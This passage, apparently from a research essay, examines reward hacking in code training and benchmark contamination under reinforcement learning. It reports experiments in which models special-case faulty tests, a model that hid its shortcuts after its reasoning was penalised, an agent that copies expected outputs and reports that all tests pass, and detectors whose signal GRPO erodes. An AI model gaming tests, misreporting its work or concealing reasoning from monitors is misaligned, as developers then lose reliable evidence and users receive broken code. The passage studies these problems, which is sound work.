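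The model with feedback in its prompt had clearly seen its failed tests. The SDPO model received the same kind of information and used it more effectively, partly because a prompt eventually fills up and the oldest feedback must be removed. If the objection to reading tests is that their contents can shape the answer, it applies to both models.

But the student doesn't necessarily learn what the teacher reads. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a related method in which the teacher reads a reference solution to a math problem. The teacher's probabilities were very similar with and without the solution, so the student could have learned little from it.

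In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models with teachers that could see reference answers, then looked for traces of what the teachers had read by trying to identify which problems had been in the training data. Their method compares the model's token probabilities with those of similar models that had not trained on the problem. Given one problem from the training data and one from outside it, the method ranked the first higher 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For the five programming models, the rate was between 84% and 90%. A simpler check, which measured how readily the model would produce the reference answer, did little better than chance. The traces also appeared in a self-distilled model, but were weaker.

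So a student can retain traces of its training without becoming noticeably more likely to recite the hidden answer. But the traces may come from practicing on the problem itself rather than from the answer. In one test, the detection rate fell only from 91.6% to 88.0% when Lu and colleagues generated the comparison text without using the answer.

The other replies are easier to apply to SDPO. Under the authorization reply, SDPO is permitted because the developer chose to show the tests to the teacher. The reply about quantity is much weaker here, since the feedback can contain expected outputs and the update is no longer based on a single score. Under the reply about use, the answer depends on the resulting programs, and on LiveCodeBench most of the gains carried over to held-out tests.

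### Training on honest solutions only

Judging the programs may not be enough, because training can also pass on the reasoning that led to them. SDPO is a form of context distillation, which *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes as moving behavior that a prompt produces into the model's parameters. One group of researchers used context distillation to test whether a model could learn to hack from solutions that contained no hacks. Turner, who argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, advised the group and had suggested that this might happen.

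The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with the tests included in the prompt. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing an input. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones, and warned that it would otherwise receive no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
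2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its final code.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples but removed the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.

On new problems from the same distribution, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. A second copy, trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place, hacked less often than before.

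The code in the examples was honest, but much of the reasoning was about the tests. Half of the examples mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning included the option of adding a condition to get around the mistake, but its final function was correct. Fine-tuning on that example reinforced both the honest function and the reasoning about working around the test. Because the instruction had been removed and nothing else in the prompt explained that reasoning, the model learned to produce it unprompted.

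The filter removed special cases but not ordinary errors, so some of the honest code was incorrect. In a random sample of ten examples that the researchers published, one program is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o then hacked more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a great deal before this training, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it. This comparison helps rule out subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. That effect seems to depend on the two models sharing a base, so it could not easily explain results across several models. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini,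 where the increase was largest.

### What the honest solutions passed on

One of several objections readers raised in the comments concerned the experiment's most striking comparison, in which training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The ordinary training had kept the instruction in the prompt, so that model could have learned to hack only when told to. The criticism is fair. This difference in prompts makes the honest solutions look worse than they were, but it doesn't affect the finding that hacking rose above its original rate.

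Another reader suspected that the filter was the cause. If it removes problems where the model tends to hack, the remaining examples may be ones where the model could get no closer to hacking than talking about it, and training would then favor the most hack-minded reasoning available. The researchers replied that, with ten samples per problem, they could often keep an honest solution even where hacks were common. That should weaken the effect, though it may not remove it.

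The language model that judged the solutions might also have missed some hacks. The researchers checked many examples by hand and removed two or three such hacks. They had seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Mislabeled hacks are therefore an unlikely explanation.

The most important gap is that nobody had trained a model on the code alone. If hacking still rose without the reasoning, something else would have to explain the increase. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable. One of them predicted that choosing solutions whose reasoning didn't mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, which would leave much of it unexplained.

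One commenter also noted that training on a piece of reasoning makes the model more likely to write similar reasoning, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that first produced it, since the model could learn an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment is much stronger evidence that training makes similar reasoning more likely than that it strengthens the original computation.

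The first claim alone is a problem for the provenance criterion. The researchers had removed every special case they could find, so a reviewer who checked the final code for values copied from tests would have approved the training data. Removing special cases from the code therefore does not guarantee that test-directed reasoning stays out of the weights.

It is much less certain how often this happens outside the experiment. The researchers used 146 examples of one kind of programming task, all written by one small model, and they deliberately changed the prompt between writing and training. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. RLVR normally updates a model on the same prompt it answered, and in this experiment training with the prompt unchanged reduced hacking.

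The result is more relevant to methods that remove part of the context on purpose. In Song and colleagues' first method, the model writes a second answer after reading a critique, then trains on that answer with the critique removed. If the critique were a list of failed tests, a correct revision could still contain reasoning about how to satisfy them, and rewarding the revision would reinforce that reasoning too. SDPO carries less of this risk because the student writes its attempts without the feedback, but its teacher could still make test-directed reasoning more likely one token at a time.

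## The same tests used for training and for measuring

Researchers who study whether benchmark scores can be trusted already treat reward as a way of exposing a model to a test. They use "contamination" to mean training a model on items that are later used to measure it. Most of their work has been on models that read the questions or answers in their training text. Wang, Li and colleagues extended the term to reinforcement learning in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). They define RL contamination as occurring when a model meets a benchmark question during training and is rewarded for its own answers, even if nobody shows it a solution. Someone who replies that a model never sees its reward might say that little has leaked in such a case.

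### Rewards for answering benchmark questions

Wang and colleagues randomly chose half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, which had 1,244 questions in total, to contaminate the training data. They trained two open-weight models in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then with a short run of GRPO on 4,096 other problems. They could add the chosen questions at either stage. Questions added during fine-tuning came with full solutions from a stronger model, while those added during GRPO appeared twice each, and the model earned reward only through its own answers.

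These are the average scores on the six benchmarks after both stages:

| Stage that included the benchmark questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO only | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| Both | 45.0% | 39.0% |

Training on the solutions raised the scores by five or six points. Training with rewards on the same questions made no significant difference, and the small changes went in opposite directions in the two models. But the GRPO runs were very short, and Wang and colleagues note that large gains usually take thousands of steps. The averages also combine the rewarded half of the questions with the other half, so a gain on only the rewarded half would be hard to see.

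Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did separate them in *From Representation to Readout*. Before RLVR, their model's accuracy on the two groups of questions differed by 0.9 percentage points. Afterwards, it answered 17.0% of the rewarded questions correctly and 8.8% of the unseen ones. The effect could be anywhere from slight to very large, because the 8.2-point gap has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9. The gap appeared without a matching rise in the signals used by likelihood-based detectors, which measure the probability the model assigns to a text.

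The gap alone doesn't show that the model memorized answers. It may have learned how to solve those particular problems, as the self-distilled models did when they improved on their training problems but not on new ones. Either way, a benchmark made up of the rewarded questions would overstate the model's performance on new questions, giving a score of 17.0% instead of 8.8%.

Reinforcement learning can also bring out the effects of contamination from pretraining. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models whose pretraining did or did not include benchmark data. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the two groups scored nearly the same at the end of pretraining, but a gap opened after further training. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked benchmark, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also widened it on benchmarks that had not leaked.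 The models therefore seem to have gained some useful skill from the leaked data, which makes it harder to tell how much a contaminated score is inflated.

### Reinforcement learning can hide contamination

Outsiders who suspect contamination usually have to look for it in the finished model. A detector scores each question by how likely the model is to have trained on it. The standard measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

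Wang and colleagues tried ten contamination detectors on the Qwen model that had trained on benchmark solutions. The best one compares the model's confidence in its answers with a second model's confidence. Its AUC was 0.89 before reinforcement learning with GRPO, 0.80 after GRPO on unrelated problems, and 0.75 after GRPO that included the benchmark questions. The AUC of a simpler detector that uses only the model's own confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after GRPO on unrelated problems. GRPO removed much of the evidence of contamination, but the contaminated model still scored five points higher than one with clean training throughout.

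A longer run had a stronger effect. After 280 steps with a smaller Qwen model, the best detector's AUC on three benchmarks had dropped from 0.91 to nearly 0.5, while the model's average score had risen from 28.8% to 31.7%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. In their account, correct answers that the model was unlikely to give hit this limit more often, and such answers are more common on questions it hasn't seen. Training then reinforces mainly the correct answers it was already likely to give, and its confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones. Their proof assumes that GRPO trains on the benchmark questions themselves, which doesn't match the runs on unrelated problems. An experiment supports the explanation better, because the simpler detector's AUC fell by only 0.02 when they removed the limit,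 compared with 0.14 when they kept it.

Detectors also did badly when contamination was the last step in training. Wang and colleagues took models already trained to reason and fine-tuned them on worked solutions to half of each benchmark's questions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the best detector from the earlier tests averaged an AUC of only 0.59. The models had also become more confident on the other half of the questions, by a similar margin.

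### Looking for the effects of reward

A question that appeared only in reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because the model did not learn to reproduce a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, built the RL-MIA benchmark for this problem. They added half of the problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems per year, to a training set of about 46,000 problems, including each one twice. They did something similar with two kinds of logic puzzle. Standard detectors based on likelihood performed close to chance.

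Their own method, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's answers to a few well-rewarded approaches. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The tester records the entropy at each token, which is near zero where the model is almost certain what comes next.
3. The tester shows the model its own answer and asks for a different approach.
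4. The tester records the entropies of the second answer and measures how similar the two sequences are.

The similarity score includes a penalty for different lengths. If the two sequences have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the answers are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.9 × 400/500 = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model couldn't leave its usual approach even when asked to, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign of training on the question. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional approach without showing the model an earlier answer, the method did little better than guessing.

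In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing by counting short fragments of reasoning that recurred in at least half of a model's answers to the same question. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training questions and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. Most of the narrowing was therefore a general effect of training, though it was greater on the training questions. Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 answers to a question and measures how much editing each would need to match the answer most similar to it. It then averages the ten smallest distances, and a low average suggests that the model was trained on the question.

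The other two methods need more access. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the model's activations layer by layer. They remove key information from a question, reword what is left, and compare the effects with those on similar questions. Removing information tended to change the activations more for training questions, while rewording changed them less. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the model with a copy from before reinforcement learning. Their method, DIBA, measures how much the model's success rate on a question has changed and how far its answers have shifted.

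| Method | Access needed | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | Tao and colleagues | 0.70 and 0.64 on the two main models |
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | 0.51 on average over eight models |
| Min-kNN Distance | Sampled answers | Zhang and colleagues | 0.70 on average over eight models |
| LaRA | Internal activations | Gwak and colleagues | 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54 on three models |
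| DIBA | Weights and an earlier copy of the model | Liu and colleagues | About 0.8 |

Self-Critique did much worse when a second group tested it. Some of the other scores may be too high. Four of the eight models in the test by Zhang and colleagues were public, and their unseen questions came from different collections than their training questions, so a detector could partly be responding to a question's difficulty or style. A plain likelihood measure reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.72 on those four models, but only 0.44 to 0.59 on the other four, where the seen and unseen puzzles were of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance still averaged 0.68 on those puzzles, so it seems to detect something about training. In a further test, it was weaker on code (0.69) than on mathematics (0.80). The concern about different sources also applies to the LaRA results, because each model's test compared 30 of its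 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026.

None of these methods is reliable enough to establish whether a model was trained on a particular question. Gwak and colleagues found that LaRA, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen problems, caught 46% of the training problems for one model and only 4% for another. Readers of a benchmark score mostly have to rely on what the developer discloses.

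The detectors show that reward can leave traces tied to a particular question, even when the model never saw an answer. This counts against the reply about visibility, at least as a claim about what the weights retain. But a trace of practice on a question is not a copy of its answer, and some questions may leave no trace. Liu and colleagues found detection weakest where the model already succeeded consistently before training, as expected, because GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all of them pass. Rewarding answers to such a question would still be contamination by Wang and colleagues' definition, even though the model learns nothing from them.

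### Rejecting models with a test or training against it

A developer can also use a test without turning it into rewards, by training several models and discarding those that fail. According to one argument from 2025, this is fundamentally different from training against the test. The argument was about tests for alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect test.

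Suppose that 10% of candidate models are good, and that 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones pass the test. Out of 100 candidates, ten are good and nine of those pass, while 90 are bad and nine of those pass. A passing model is therefore good with probability 9/18, or 50%. The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

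Here the odds that a model is good start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by nine. Since 18% of models pass, the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to every training run. The argument's premise is that a tiny change to the weights can make any failing model pass without making a bad model good. Training will probably produce that change, because it is much easier than fixing what is wrong with the model. Nearly all 100 candidates then pass, but only ten are good, so the probability that a passing model is good stays near 10%.

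The argument depends on how easily training can get bad models to pass, which varies by test. In October 2026 Google reported that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and that the model then disclosed its shortcuts less often.

But good candidates may be much rarer, and tests much worse. If 1% of candidates are good and a good one is only twice as likely to pass, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, so a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. The repair tool RSRepair had this problem, since it found correct patches for few of the defects it appeared to fix. Several independent tests would help. In the first example, a second independent test as good as the first would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. But tests often miss the same faults, and candidates from one developer may all be good or all be bad, in which case rejecting some of them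 achieves nothing.

A published response goes further and disputes the clean division between training and testing. Almost anything a developer rewards correlates somewhat with being a good model, so most training losses already contain many imperfect proxies for it. A rule against training on such proxies would forbid most training. The response also points out that the probability of ending up with a good model depends on both factors in the formula. Training on a proxy may make it less informative as a test but also increase the share of good candidates. If training against the test raised that share from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% from rejection alone.

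This is correct, and developers use RLVR for much the same reason. Rewarding a model for passing tests usually makes it write correct code more often. But in the 60% example, every model passes, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. To know that the share is 60% and not 10%, the developer needs another test that training has not affected.

Developers rarely stick to either extreme. They check a validation score, change the training and try again, which gradually uses up the feedback budget described for the ImageNet server.

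### Fair to train on, unfair to cite

Whether a developer may reward a model on a test is therefore a separate question from whether the developer may later cite that test as independent evidence. A developer could reward a model on every question in a public benchmark without doing anything wrong, and the model might even improve. But it would be wrong to publish the benchmark score as though the questions were new to the model. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, that score would be nearly twice the model's accuracy on unseen questions. Disclosing the training would avoid misleading anyone, but the score would still be a poor guide to how the model handles new questions.

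This distinction answers much of the argument that RLVR taints everything a model writes. Training on the three tests for `digit_sum` makes them weak evidence about the trained model, but a correct loop is still correct, and anyone who doubts it can run it on a new input, such as 58.

The same reasoning applies within an episode when an agent copies expected outputs into a table and then reports that all tests pass. It is using the tests as evidence after taking its answers from them. A developer who trains on a benchmark and advertises the score makes the same mistake over many episodes.

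A rule about evidence can't fully explain what is wrong with hardcoding, because it doesn't prohibit the table itself. Even if the agent admits that it copied the table and nobody cites the tests as evidence, the user still has a function that fails on 58.

It is still unclear what makes a test "independent". Most people would accept a score on the 2025 AIME from a model that had earned rewards on the 2024 problems, but few would accept a score on the 2024 problems with the names changed. Zhang and colleagues found that their detector worked almost as well on reworded training questions, with an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.72, so rewording does little to make a question new to the model. Judging independence requires deciding which differences between two tests matter, just as applying invariance requires deciding which details of a test are incidental.

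This form of the question is easier to investigate because a developer can divide the test questions into two groups before training, reward the model on only one group, and compare its accuracy on both. But if both groups contain the same mistake or omit the same cases, the model can score equally well on each and still be wrong, because the comparison detects only differences between the groups.
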